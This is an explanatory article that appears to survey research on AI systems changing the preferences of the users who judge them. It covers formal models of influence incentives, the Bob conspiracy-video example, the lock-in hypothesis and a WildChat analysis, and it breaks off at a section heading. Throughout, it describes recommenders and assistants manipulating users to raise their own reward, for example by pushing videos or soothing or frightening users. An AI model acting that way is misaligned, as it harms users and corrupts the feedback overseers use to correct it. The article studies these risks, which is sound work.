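# AI systems that change the preferences by which they are judged

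## How a system can change the people who judge it

AI systems choose much of what people read, watch and buy online, and chatbots answer many of their questions. The people who use these systems also judge them. They click or scroll past, rate an answer, complain, cancel a subscription, or vote for a politician who promises new rules. Developers and governments treat these reactions as a main sign of whether a system does harm. This works as long as the system doesn't much change what its users want. If it does, it can keep or even increase their approval while its results get worse by the standards they held before.

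A *preference* is what a person wants or ranks higher, and a *belief* is what a person takes to be true. A *recommender system* is software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. *User feedback* means the signals, such as clicks or thumbs-up ratings, that developers use to judge or train a system. Some developers train with *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In a recommender, the reward at each step is generally a click or another sign of engagement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that users supply this reward based on their state of mind at the time. The reward therefore doesn't measure what they wanted when they first installed the app.

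### The correction loop and its failure

Ordinarily, people use a system, compare the result with what they wanted, and signal approval or displeasure. The developer or a regulator then changes the system, and people judge the new version.

Commercial aviation shows how well correction can work, given time. According to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), about one flight in 16 million now ends in a fatal accident, and deaths per passenger-kilometer fell about a hundredfold over 50 years. Airlines and regulators had an advantage that the makers of a news feed lack, because flying does not change what counts as a crash. The death toll is an *independent standard*, a measure of harm whose meaning the system being judged could not change.

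*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes recommenders that maximize clicks, likes, shares and dwell time (how long a user lingers on an item) as stand-ins for what people want. What the recommender shows influences users' behavior, which becomes the next round of training data. The change in users can be too gradual for anyone to report. People usually complain about one bad answer or one offensive post, but *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that repeated, personalized exchanges can create risks that are hard to detect in any single exchange.

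Suppose a woman rates a news app 3 out of 5, then rates it 4.5 a year later, and the developer concludes that the app has improved. Suppose also that a year ago she would have given today's feed a 2. A year of ordinary life without the app would have made her slightly less critical, so that she would now give the same feed 2.5.

| Who rates | Which feed | Rating | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
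| The user a year ago | Last year's | 3 | Yes |
| The user today | Today's | 4.5 | Yes |
| The user as she was a year ago | Today's | 2 | No |
| The user as she would be today without the app | Today's | 2.5 | No |

The recorded rise of 1.5 points combines a loss of 1 and a gain of 2.5. By her old standard, the feed fell from 3 to 2. Her standard then changed, which raised her rating of that same feed from 2 to 4.5. The developer would see the same two ratings, 3 and 4.5, if the feed had improved enough for last year's user to give it 4.5.

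The app caused 2 of the 2.5 points, and the other half point would have come anyway. The way a person's preferences would have developed without the system is the *no-system baseline*, and a change in her preferences that would not have happened without the system is an *induced preference shift*. The two unseen ratings have to be estimated because no log contains them. One would have to come from her earlier self, and the other from the person she would have become without the app.

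Carroll and colleagues give a less numerical example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it earns more reward by soothing her worries about health than by steadily encouraging her to eat better. Alice ends up eating badly, free of guilt and truly satisfied, though she might have found this outcome horrifying when she made the request. Carroll and colleagues argue that most methods for aligning AI with human preferences assume a single, fixed set of preferences, so they cannot represent the conflict between Alice's earlier and later ones. Deciding which should take priority is a version of an older philosophical problem about selves that change over time.

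A person's later judgment can be better than their earlier one. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a user who at first enjoys food recommendations that match their culture, then learns to recognize stereotyping and comes to find the same recommendations reductive. Their rating falls even though the system has not changed, and many people would trust the later judgment more. Auditors who treat a user's idea of harm as stable will misread both this user and Alice.

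### False beliefs, lost skill and changed preferences

A judge can fail in several ways that call for different remedies. The woman with the news app might give it 4.5 because she falsely believes its stories are accurate, in which case good evidence should bring the rating down. She might instead have read only the app's summaries for a year and lost the ability to tell a well-sourced report from a thin one. Then she needs practice, because correcting one story will not help her judge the next. Or she might know that the stories are thin, be able to pick out better ones, and still want these. In that case her preferences have changed, and no fact or lesson will restore the old rating, because nothing is wrong by her current standards.

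This section covers changes in people's preferences, and in their beliefs where these alter what people approve of. The two are clear enough to distinguish in principle. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) separates mental states that inform people about what the world is like from those that inform them about what it ought to be like. The distinction is less clear in real cases. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites evidence that exposure to a fake news story makes people rate it as more accurate. That error in belief is measurable because the story is false whatever a feed does, but the paper only presumes that interest in such stories also rises. Carroll and colleagues use a formal model with a single "cognitive state" that covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything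 else that affects how a person evaluates an outcome.

Losing a skill can also change a person's preferences. Franklin and colleagues note that people on average prefer activities they find easier. If that holds for reading, a user who has lost the habit of reading long articles may stop wanting them, and her approval of short ones will be sincere.

### Persuasion, manipulation and exposure

A system can change a user without wronging them. *Persuasion* means offering someone reasons or evidence that they can weigh. Franklin and colleagues adopt the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of *manipulation* as influence that fails to engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. *Mere exposure* means putting content in front of someone without trying to influence them.

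These distinctions matter because too broad a definition would count ordinary learning as manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) criticizes earlier work that equated manipulation with "any significant change in preference". Krueger and colleagues likewise say that designers should not try to prevent changes that result from good arguments or evidence. They add that removing a system's incentive to change people is different from giving it an incentive to keep them as they are, and is often better.

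Exposure to content can change what people click on, whether or not it changes what they want. A person who discovers a cooking channel and watches forty of its videos will click differently, but may want just what they wanted before, having learned only that the channel exists. Months of the same channel might also change their taste, without any argument or trick. A developer who looks only at behavior will struggle to tell these two cases apart. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) lists three possible explanations when a recommender keeps getting better at its job: it may have learned about its users, the users may have changed, or it may have taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

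People do not reliably notice when something has bypassed their judgment. Slides by Franklin (2022) describe a 2012 experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg in which participants stated their preferences and the experimenters then secretly altered the recorded answers. Participants often changed their views to match the false record, which the experimenters could detect because they knew the original answers. This is evidence against the idea that people will protest when someone tampers with their preferences, though the experiment did not involve AI and does not show how long such changes last.

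### Where the idea came from

The best-known statement of the worry comes from *Human Compatible* (2019), by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell considers the algorithms that select content on social media, which companies typically design to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. He writes that the solution "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than just to show people what they already like, because it is easier to find items that a predictable user will click on. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he says, so the algorithm gains by making users more extreme. He counts the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences.

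The argument holds only if some users are easier to predict than others and a sequence of posts can make users more predictable. Training must also find that sequence, and the eventual gain must outweigh the clicks the system gives up while changing users. For political consequences on the scale Russell describes, the effect would also have to be very large.

Russell offers no measurements of this effect, and the passage cites no study of users. In its one endnote, he discusses which types of algorithm would produce the effect. He writes that a simple supervised learner, which fits its predictions to past examples, may not produce it unless a company combines it with A/B testing, where different users get different versions and the company compares the results. He expects the effect from reinforcement learning, and from bandit algorithms (which try out options and come to favor those that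 earn more reward) if they keep some representation of the user's state or history. The claim about bandits is open to dispute, because many bandit algorithms optimize only the immediate reward, such as the next click. Krueger and colleagues argue that such a learner has no incentive to shift its users, because a shift can increase only later rewards. They also found it harder than one might think to make a learner that short-sighted.

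Russell's mechanism requires an *influence incentive*, meaning that a system scores better by changing people than by leaving them as they were. Changing someone's politics is slow and uncertain, so a recommender's gain from doing it might be too small to detect next to its gain from showing people what they will click on today. Extreme content may also draw clicks right away, in which case a system would serve it even if it never changed anyone. An induced preference shift can happen without an influence incentive. If a feed makes people more extreme purely as a side effect, their later ratings are just as compromised, although the remedy may well differ.

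The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* traces many of social media's problems to platform design and human behavior together. It gives the example of US politicians who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention.

Later work kept the core of Russell's claim but dropped the political forecast. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies the incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. Such shifts need not make anyone more extreme. Krueger and colleagues treat the same behavior as one case of auto-induced distributional shift, in which a system's outputs change its own future inputs.

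AI safety researchers have also worried about systems with far better objectives than click-through. An image classifier can work well on familiar pictures but fail badly on unusual ones, and someone who searches for such failures can usually find them. Human values may have the same weakness. Even without a greedy company or a careless engineer, an assistant that sincerely tries to work out what people most want could find options they cannot resist, or moral arguments that are wrong but extremely convincing. It could also give people new powers faster than their moral thinking can adjust.

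Deliberate attempts to change people's values are a separate danger, and the attacker seems to have an easier job than the defender. Someone who uses AI to instill a value can check whether people have adopted it, and can train the system toward that result. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody has a good test for that. People do have a real safeguard in their ability to reason explicitly as well as react. They often feel confused when the two disagree, and human reasoning has coped with environments very unlike the one it evolved in. But this safeguard fails when reasoning and reaction go wrong in the same direction, as they do whenever someone argues their way to a conclusion they already wanted. It is hard to say how well it would work against a system that searches for such failures.

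By 2022, Franklin and colleagues thought the problem needed its own field, which they called Preference Science. They define a preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. In their framework, preferences respond to a person's skills, the environment in which they choose, and their own past behavior. Past behavior matters most for feeds. Preferences shape behavior, but new preferences often follow from behavior too, so a designer who claims only to nudge what people do may end up changing what they want. An AI built to satisfy human preferences may also change them, and Franklin and colleagues call any project to build such an AI futile unless it acknowledges this.

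Franklin and colleagues also ask which preference changes are acceptable, and look for the answer in people's own attitudes. *Meta-preferences* are preferences about what one's preferences should be, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. *Preference-change preferences* concern the process: someone may be happy to end up loving opera and still object to getting there through subliminal messages. Franklin and colleagues argue against relying instead on what a person would want after calm reflection with full information, because favoring calm reflection is itself a meta-preference, and some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of life. Their proposal has a gap, because a system that can change what people want might also change the meta-preferences used to judge whether that change is acceptable.

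Some researchers have since made the question central to AI alignment. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes a proposal by Kanwal and Tran from the same year to treat alignment as "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences". It also warns against the most obvious safeguard, tying each assistant firmly to what its user wanted in the past. Values change between generations and as circumstances change, and assistants that hold millions of people to their old preferences could slow that change, which would itself greatly influence what people want.

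## Formal models of when changing people pays

Russell's mechanism works only if the later gain from changing a user outweighs the clicks the system loses while changing them. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model for working out whether it does in a given case.

### A reward that changes with the person

Most reinforcement learning starts from a *Markov decision process*, a standard way to describe a problem solved one step at a time. It consists of the states the world can be in, the available actions, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each move. Training searches for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. R never changes, which suits chess, where a checkmate counts the same on move 10 as on move 60, but suits people less well because their preferences can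 change.

In the *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* of Carroll and colleagues, R varies with the person's state of mind. The model has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world outside the person
- Θ (theta), the person's possible states of mind, each with the symbol θ
- A, the system's possible actions
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ when the system takes action a in world s with the person in state θ
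- Rθ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in state θ would give to that step

T includes the system's influence on the person, since one action can change both the world and the person. The same video can then be worth −100 to someone in one state of mind and +100 to them in another. The model doesn't specify which value should count, but training a system requires choosing. By default, recommenders that use reinforcement learning score each step according to the user's state of mind at that step, then add up the scores over the *horizon* H, the number of future steps whose reward counts in training. Carroll and colleagues call this total *real-time reward*, one of eight candidate objectives they compare.

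We can treat a person's state of mind as part of the state of the world and use one fixed reward function, but someone must still choose how that function scores each step. One option, scoring each step by the person's state of mind at the time, is equivalent to real-time reward.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

The main example has a single user, Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy videos. At each step the system either pushes one at him or does nothing. A push turns him into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and a step without a push returns him to his natural state.

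| Bob's state of mind | Reward for a push | Reward for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

The opening push reaches Bob while he still hates such videos, so it scores −100. Every later push reaches a convert and scores 100.

| Horizon | Push at every step | Do nothing at every step | The same pushes, scored by Bob as he began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 | −100 |
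| 2 | 0 | 20 | −200 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | −300 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 | −400 |

Over H steps, pushing earns 100(H − 2) and doing nothing earns 10H, so pushing earns more once H exceeds about 2.2, which means at any horizon of 3 or more steps. Plans that mix the two earn no more than pushing does at those horizons, because waiting a step replaces a reward of 100 with one of 10, and stopping after Bob has converted loses 100.

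The last column is an independent standard because Bob's original state of mind is fixed before the first push. A developer would see only one terrible rating and then a run of excellent ones, much like the ratings from a user who needed a little time to get used to the product.

One can object that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is really so bad, natural Bob should score the opening push far below −100, and lower still the longer the effect will last. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores to protect his new life, natural Bob could lower his again, and so on without end. This reply is only partly convincing, since a critic could ask for one honest estimate of the lifetime harm instead of scores that keep changing in response to each other. But a recommender doesn't receive such estimates, and a click is a reaction to one video that carries no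 information about the next ten years.

More fundamentally, real-time reward adds up scores from different states of mind as if they shared a scale. Suppose a person at first gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, but after being influenced gives them 25 and 20. In both states she prefers being left alone by 5 points. Over three steps, leaving her alone scores 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gets the higher total by making her a more generous rater, against her wishes both before and after the change. Judging a product by its average star rating has the same weakness.

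The rewards and probabilities in the model do not distinguish good influence from bad. In a second example with the same numbers as Bob's, an AI personal trainer nudges a tired woman named Diana to get off the couch. She resents the nudge, then feels energized and is glad of it. Many people would want the trainer to push Diana and the video site to leave Bob alone, but any rule based only on the rewards and probabilities must treat the two cases alike.

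### What counts as an incentive

Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence on a person by comparison with a policy that does nothing at every step. The states of mind the person would pass through under that policy, with their probabilities, formalize the no-system baseline. A policy influences the person if it changes any of those probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if *every* policy that maximizes it influences the person. If even one of those policies did not, the developer could choose it and do just as well on the objective.

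This definition is broader than the everyday meaning of "incentive." If an objective rewarded a feed only for being random, the random posts might still shift what people want. Under this definition, there would then be an incentive, even though the shift would not increase the feed's reward. Some earlier theorists would have called the shift an accidental side effect, but Carroll and colleagues include it because the person ends up changed either way.

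Under some conditions, a system that learns its reward function as it operates cannot gain from manipulation. One such condition is that what it learns depends only on facts outside its control. Learning then amounts to updating on evidence, and no action can steer it. A weaker condition lets actions affect what the system learns, provided that they do not shift the result in any direction on average. Training on Bob's clicks meets neither condition, because a push changes his scores every time.

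Theorem 1 gives a general condition under which the incentive must appear. It covers worlds with finitely many states in which every action has a certain outcome. The person has two possible states of mind and begins in the original one. Only a particular action, in a situation the system can reach, moves her to the new one, and she can never go back. Write r̄ for the average real-time reward per step over an endless run. If some policy satisfies

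r̄(after changing her) − highest r̄(without ever changing her) > ε

for some positive ε, then with a long enough horizon every policy that maximizes real-time reward will change her.

The proof compares an early loss with a later gain. Bringing about the change takes a limited number of steps, so the loss is limited too. Each later step earns at least ε more on average, so over enough steps the gain exceeds the loss. If changing someone loses 110 points at the start and then gains 1 point a step, the break-even horizon is about 110 steps. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers as soon as the pushes stop, but the arithmetic in his case works the same way.

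The theorem concerns the best possible policy, which training might never find. It also assumes that the changed person yields more reward, which is what matters most in practice. Only evidence about real users can show whether they become easier to please after some change.

### Longer and shorter horizons

If long horizons create the incentive to change people, one remedy is to keep them short, as several researchers, including Krueger and colleagues, had argued. Others had found harmful influence even at a horizon of one step. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon.

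A longer horizon lets a system use slower kinds of influence. If changing a user's politics takes ten steps, a system that trains over five steps cannot do it. A longer horizon also gives the system time to make up for what it gave up to change the person, as with Bob. But it can also make influence less worthwhile, because it can include later drawbacks that a shorter horizon leaves out.

Clickbait is the standard example. A misleading headline wins a click now but disillusions the user with the site, so she clicks less later. A system that counts only the next click will choose the misleading headline, while one that also counts later clicks has an incentive to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to get rid of clickbait. But longer horizons could also make habit-forming strategies feasible, since those take many steps to work.

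All three effects appear in one constructed example. Doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on.

| Horizon | Total from influence | Total from doing nothing | Does influence pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not yet possible) | 1 | No |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | No |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Yes |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | No |

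A developer who checked this system at horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive to influence people at either, and could easily conclude that there was none in between. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which the incentive exists at every odd horizon and at no even one, though they don't expect such cases in practice.

A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how much longer the user would watch in that session. The rest of the session depends on what the system recommends next, and each round of retraining builds that into the predictions, so what looks like a one-step decision also reflects later steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining ends at the same policy that reinforcement learning would find over the whole session. The effective horizon is then the longest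 one in the metric. Real platforms retrain on imperfect data and reshuffle results to add variety, and their users change for other reasons. These factors may weaken the effect, but Carroll and colleagues say nobody had yet studied by how much.

The model rests on some generous assumptions. It treats a person's possible reward functions, and how she moves between them, as known, but a real developer would have to infer both from behavior. It also needs a "do nothing" action, and a feed has no natural one because something has to appear at the top of the screen. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a site that ranks by upvotes would show it, but they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. A different default would change which policies count as influence. The examples prove that an objective can reward unwanted influence,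 but do not show how often this happens.

### A model that learns from its own students

People's views can also shift and stay changed when no system benefits. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn from what people write and then influence what people write next. The paper defines *lock-in* as a state in which one set of ideas has become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. Carroll and colleagues use a similar term when a system keeps one person in a single state of mind, but here lock-in affects a whole population and is caused by a mistake about where information comes from.

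In the formal version, N agents (one language model and its N − 1 users) try to estimate the same fixed quantity μ, such as the distance to a star. At each step, every agent takes its own noisy measurement. The confidence of an estimate is its *precision*, which is one divided by its variance. After t measurements with noise variance σ², an agent's private evidence has precision t/σ², which grows by 1/σ² at each step.

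The users also hear the model's estimate and average it with their own, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. They multiply the model's stated precision by a trust level λ₂. At 0 they ignore the model, at 1 they accept its stated precision, and above 1 they trust it more than themselves. The model treats each user's report the same way, with trust level λ₁. Users do not talk to one another.

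Each side wrongly treats the other as an independent source. A user tells the model what she thinks, and the model blends this into its answer. She then counts the answer as new support for her view, although it partly repeats what she told the model. This makes her more confident than her evidence warrants, and the model then learns from that extra confidence.

To see when this gets out of hand, follow one unit of confidence held by the model. Each user takes on λ₂ of it. The model then hears from N − 1 users and takes λ₁ of what each one passes on, so (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units come back. If less than one unit comes back, the echo dies down and the measurements decide the outcome. If more than one comes back, the echo grows exponentially while private evidence grows only in a straight line. New measurements then count for less and less, and the group settles wherever its early errors happened to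 leave it. The threshold for lock-in is therefore

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

The growth factor for a single step is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of who trusts whom. It equals the square root of (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, so it passes 1 when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ does. The group settles on μ with probability 1 at or below this threshold and with probability 0 above it. Qiu and colleagues checked this with 15 numerical runs at each of three values. At 0.9 the runs approached the truth, at 1.0 they approached it with too much confidence, and at 1.1 every run ended on a wrong value.

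With 101 agents, N − 1 is 100:

| Model's trust in each user (λ₁) | Each user's trust in the model (λ₂) | 100λ₁λ₂ | Where the group settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | The truth |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 | The truth |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | The truth, just |
| 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.21 | A wrong value |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | A wrong value |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | A wrong value |

Trust of a little over one-tenth in each direction is enough, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. Even millions of users would not necessarily push a system past the threshold, because, as they point out, trust tends to fall as groups grow. A poll of 5 million people, for example, may sway a reader less than a private talk with five friends. If a model gave all its users together the weight of one source, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the threshold would reduce to λ₂ > 1. Lock-in would then require users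 to trust the model more than their own evidence, however many users there were. The risk of lock-in therefore depends heavily on whether a model's total trust in its users grows with their number.

The condition for lock-in is also different for personal assistants. With one user and one model, N is 2 and lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ > 1, so at least one of them must give the other more weight than itself. Qiu and colleagues still expect personalization only to replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, and an assistant built to please a single user might well give that user this much weight.

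The theorem rules out the group locking in to exactly μ but does not give the size of the error. The group could lock in to a value close to μ, because when a hundred users measure independently, their early errors partly cancel. Its excess confidence might do more damage than the error, because the group would hardly respond if the true value later changed.

The users in this model also never realize that the machine is learning from them, though a user who knew this could discount its agreement. Real language models get some of their knowledge from sources other than users' opinions, and people check facts. Qiu and colleagues mention both as forces against lock-in but leave open how strong they are. The result still holds when trust differs between users and drifts slowly over time.

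### A simulated forum and a year of chatbot logs

Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in ordinary language. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 agents with opinions on topics from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether people will remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals because she did not step down after a cancer diagnosis. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority," also GPT-4.1-Nano, and updated their opinions. The agents' prompts described the authority as having expertise, but it drew its opinions from the agents themselves.

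A larger model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extremes. On all four topics, the opinions clustered near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, they started in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all of them were close to 0.9. The result held across eight runs.

The bunching fits the theory. The move to the extremes is weaker evidence, because the prompts required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and did not allow the agents to call the issue complex. The agents never received new evidence about the topics, so the simulation could not test whether the group would have resisted it. All 100 agents were also copies of one model, which makes agreement easier than among people.

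For evidence from real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that appeared to be automated, extracted more than 5 million concepts from the rest, and arranged these in a tree, with broad themes near the root and specific ideas at the tips. Their main measure of diversity is the size of the smallest branch that contains two random concepts from users' messages, so a larger branch means more varied messages. They looked most closely at the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

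If the loop were narrowing people's ideas, diversity should fall over time. Among value-related concepts, it fell for users of GPT-4 but rose for users of the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo, both statistically significant trends. For GPT-3.5-turbo users, it also rose significantly on two of the five other measures. Across concepts of every kind, diversity fell for users of both models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that diversity may have risen where it did because people were discovering more things to do with a versatile tool. Diversity tended to rise with use among light users and to fall among the heaviest users, though people who found the chatbot dull may have left.

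The stronger result concerns the dates when the website switched to a new model version. Developers train new versions on newer human data, so each switch should strengthen the feedback loop. On the main measure, the diversity trend bent downward at all three switches in the data. Qiu and colleagues argue that most other influences change smoothly and would not produce a sudden bend. They also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for language, time and habits of use. More version switches were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant on only two.

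Switching to a new version changes everything about a chatbot at once, including its style, its skills and what it refuses to discuss. A bend in the trend on that date is therefore evidence that the new version mattered, but much weaker evidence that recycled human opinion was the reason. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred. The analysis also relies on the variety of what people typed, which a chatbot can change without altering anyone's values. For example, if a new version is better at drafting sermons, more people will ask it for sermons. The analysis did not measure whether users' views became less accurate, or worse by their earlier standards.

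### From facts to values

The theorem is about estimating a single number, μ, while the simulation and the chatbot analysis are mostly about moral and political opinion. The theorem is hard to apply to such opinions because it assumes that μ exists whatever anyone thinks of it, that new measurements keep arriving, and that being wrong means differing from μ. Someone deciding how much to care about animals has no such number to measure. Agreement on values is also not in itself a sign of error, since the near-universal rejection of slavery reduced the diversity of opinion too.

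Suppose instead that each user has her own right answer, which she gradually discovers through experience. Qiu and colleagues do not analyze this case, but applying their equations to it shows that staying below the lock-in threshold is no longer safe. With 100 users and trust of 0.05 each way, far below the threshold, the model's estimate still makes up a quarter or more of each user's settled view. This would be harmless if all users were estimating the same fact, because the model's estimate would also reach the truth. But since their right answers differ, the model permanently pulls each user toward the average, leaving her with values that are partly other people's. This happens even though no user becomes absurdly overconfident and the feedback between users and model does not grow out of control.

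The Dynamic Reward model has the opposite limitation. It can represent people who want different things at different times, but it contains no facts against which to check their beliefs. If the videos only convinced Bob of a false claim, outside evidence could expose the error, but the model can judge the videos only by what Bob wanted before or after watching them.

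## Which version of a person can say that a change was harmful

Bob opposes the conspiracy videos before he watches them and wants more of them afterward. Most people would side with the earlier Bob. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He never pursues it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to start. Siding with the earlier Derek goes badly, because he will hate the life if he does become a poet.

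Carroll and colleagues adapted the story from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit's book about what people have reason to do and what makes someone the same person over time. The rule "do what the person wanted at the start" protects Bob but pushes the character Derek into years of misery.

### Six judges and eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which relies on someone's judgment of what the system does. In the formulas below, R(θ, t) is the reward that a person in state of mind θ would give to what happens at step t. The person's state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θₑ at the end. P₀ is the probability of a state if the system does nothing, and Σ without a label sums over the steps.

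| Who judges | Objective | What the system maximizes, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier self | Initial reward | Σ R(θ₀, t) |
| The later self | Final reward | Σ R(θₑ, t) |
| The self at each moment | Real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t) |
| The self at this moment only | Myopic reward | R(θₜ, t) for the next step alone |
| The self without the system | Natural shifts reward | Σ over t and θ of P₀(θₜ = θ) × R(θ, t) |
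| The self without the system, as a limit | Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the probabilities of all the person's states unchanged |
| An idealized self, θ* | Privileged reward | Σ R(θ*, t) |
| Every possible self | ParetoUD | No single total: every self must rate the policy at least as high as doing nothing, and no other such policy may be better for one self and worse for none |

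As before, natural Bob scores a push at −100 and inaction at 10, while influenced Bob scores them at 100 and −100. The next table applies each objective to three steps of either pushing or doing nothing, starting with natural Bob. The last two columns show what each objective favors for each version of Bob.

| Objective | Bob: three pushes | Bob: nothing | Favored for Bob | Favored for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
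| Initial | −300 | 30 | Nothing | Push him to write |
| Final | 300 | 30 | Push | Push him to write until the last step, then stop |
| Real-time | 100 | 30 | Push | Nothing |
| Myopic (first step) | −100 | 10 | Nothing | Push him to write |
| Natural shifts | −300 | 30 | Nothing | Push him to write |
| Constrained real-time | Forbidden | 30 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Privileged, original self | −300 | 30 | Nothing | Push him to write |
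| Privileged, changed self | 300 | −300 | Push | Nothing |
| ParetoUD | Forbidden | Allowed | Nothing | Nothing |

Carroll and colleagues count pushing as the wrong result for both men, though they present this as their own judgment and expect some readers to disagree. By that measure, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD give the right result in both cases with one fixed rule, and in both cases the system does nothing. Privileged reward can also give the right result, but only if someone has already judged which self is the right one for each man.

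Training a chatbot, like training a recommender, can resemble one of these objectives. When people rate its answers after reading them, training resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, and myopic reward if each answer does. Learning a user's preferences once and then training a system to satisfy them is close to optimizing initial reward. These matches are loose because real feedback comes from many people in many states of mind. Training combines that feedback into one reward, which in effect privileges a self that nobody chose and that may not match any actual person.

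### The earlier self

A system can't rewrite the earlier self's recorded preferences, but by continuing to serve them it can stop her from outgrowing them.

Suppose a developer records what a man wants from a therapy chatbot in his first week, then trains the chatbot over long simulated conversations to satisfy those preferences. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought that week, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have questioned them later. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Likewise, if a user was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his preferences, and later lost interest by chance, the system would score best by drawing him back in. Asking him again at intervals may not help, because if the system keeps him in the same state of mind, he will keep giving the same answer.

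The system can also gain by preventing small, harmless experiments. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of the video game *Overcooked* in which a person and a robot run a kitchen together, and the person comes to enjoy whichever job she does. At first she cares only about the team's score and delivering plates. As she passes the onions, she could help the score by dropping one in a pot with almost no effort, but doing so would shift half her interest to onions. A robot trained on her initial preferences should therefore stop her from adding that first onion.

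Satisfying a person's earlier preferences can also mean replacing them. In another constructed case, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. His assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, which his original self rates at 0, up from −1, but his new, anxious self rates at −5. Derek's case has the same structure. His ambitious self approves of every year of poetry, while the self who lives those years rates each step at −10.

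It can also be hard to establish what the earlier self wanted. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. These can conflict within one person at the same time. The preferences people express also depend on how they are asked. For example, people favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. A record of what a user wanted before using a system therefore partly reflects the wording of the questions.

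Parfit's argument raises a deeper doubt about whether old preferences keep their authority. He contrasts two theories of what a person has most reason to do. According to the *self-interest theory*, she should do what is best for her over her whole life, giving equal weight to all its parts. According to the *present-aim theory*, she should do what best achieves what she wants or values now. The self-interest theory lets her favor herself over other people because she has to decide from her own point of view. Parfit replies that she also has to decide from her *present* point of view, so a defender of the theory must explain why she may favor herself over other people but not the present over other times. If one person can have a reason that another lacks, she can also have a reason at one time that she lacks at another, and she can lose a reason when her aim changes.

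This helps Bob only until the videos change his preferences. Natural Bob has good reason to avoid them, but on the present-aim theory, a converted Bob may have no reason to undo the change. However, Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts Parfit's case for the thesis that we have no reason to fulfill desires we no longer care about.

### The later self and sour grapes

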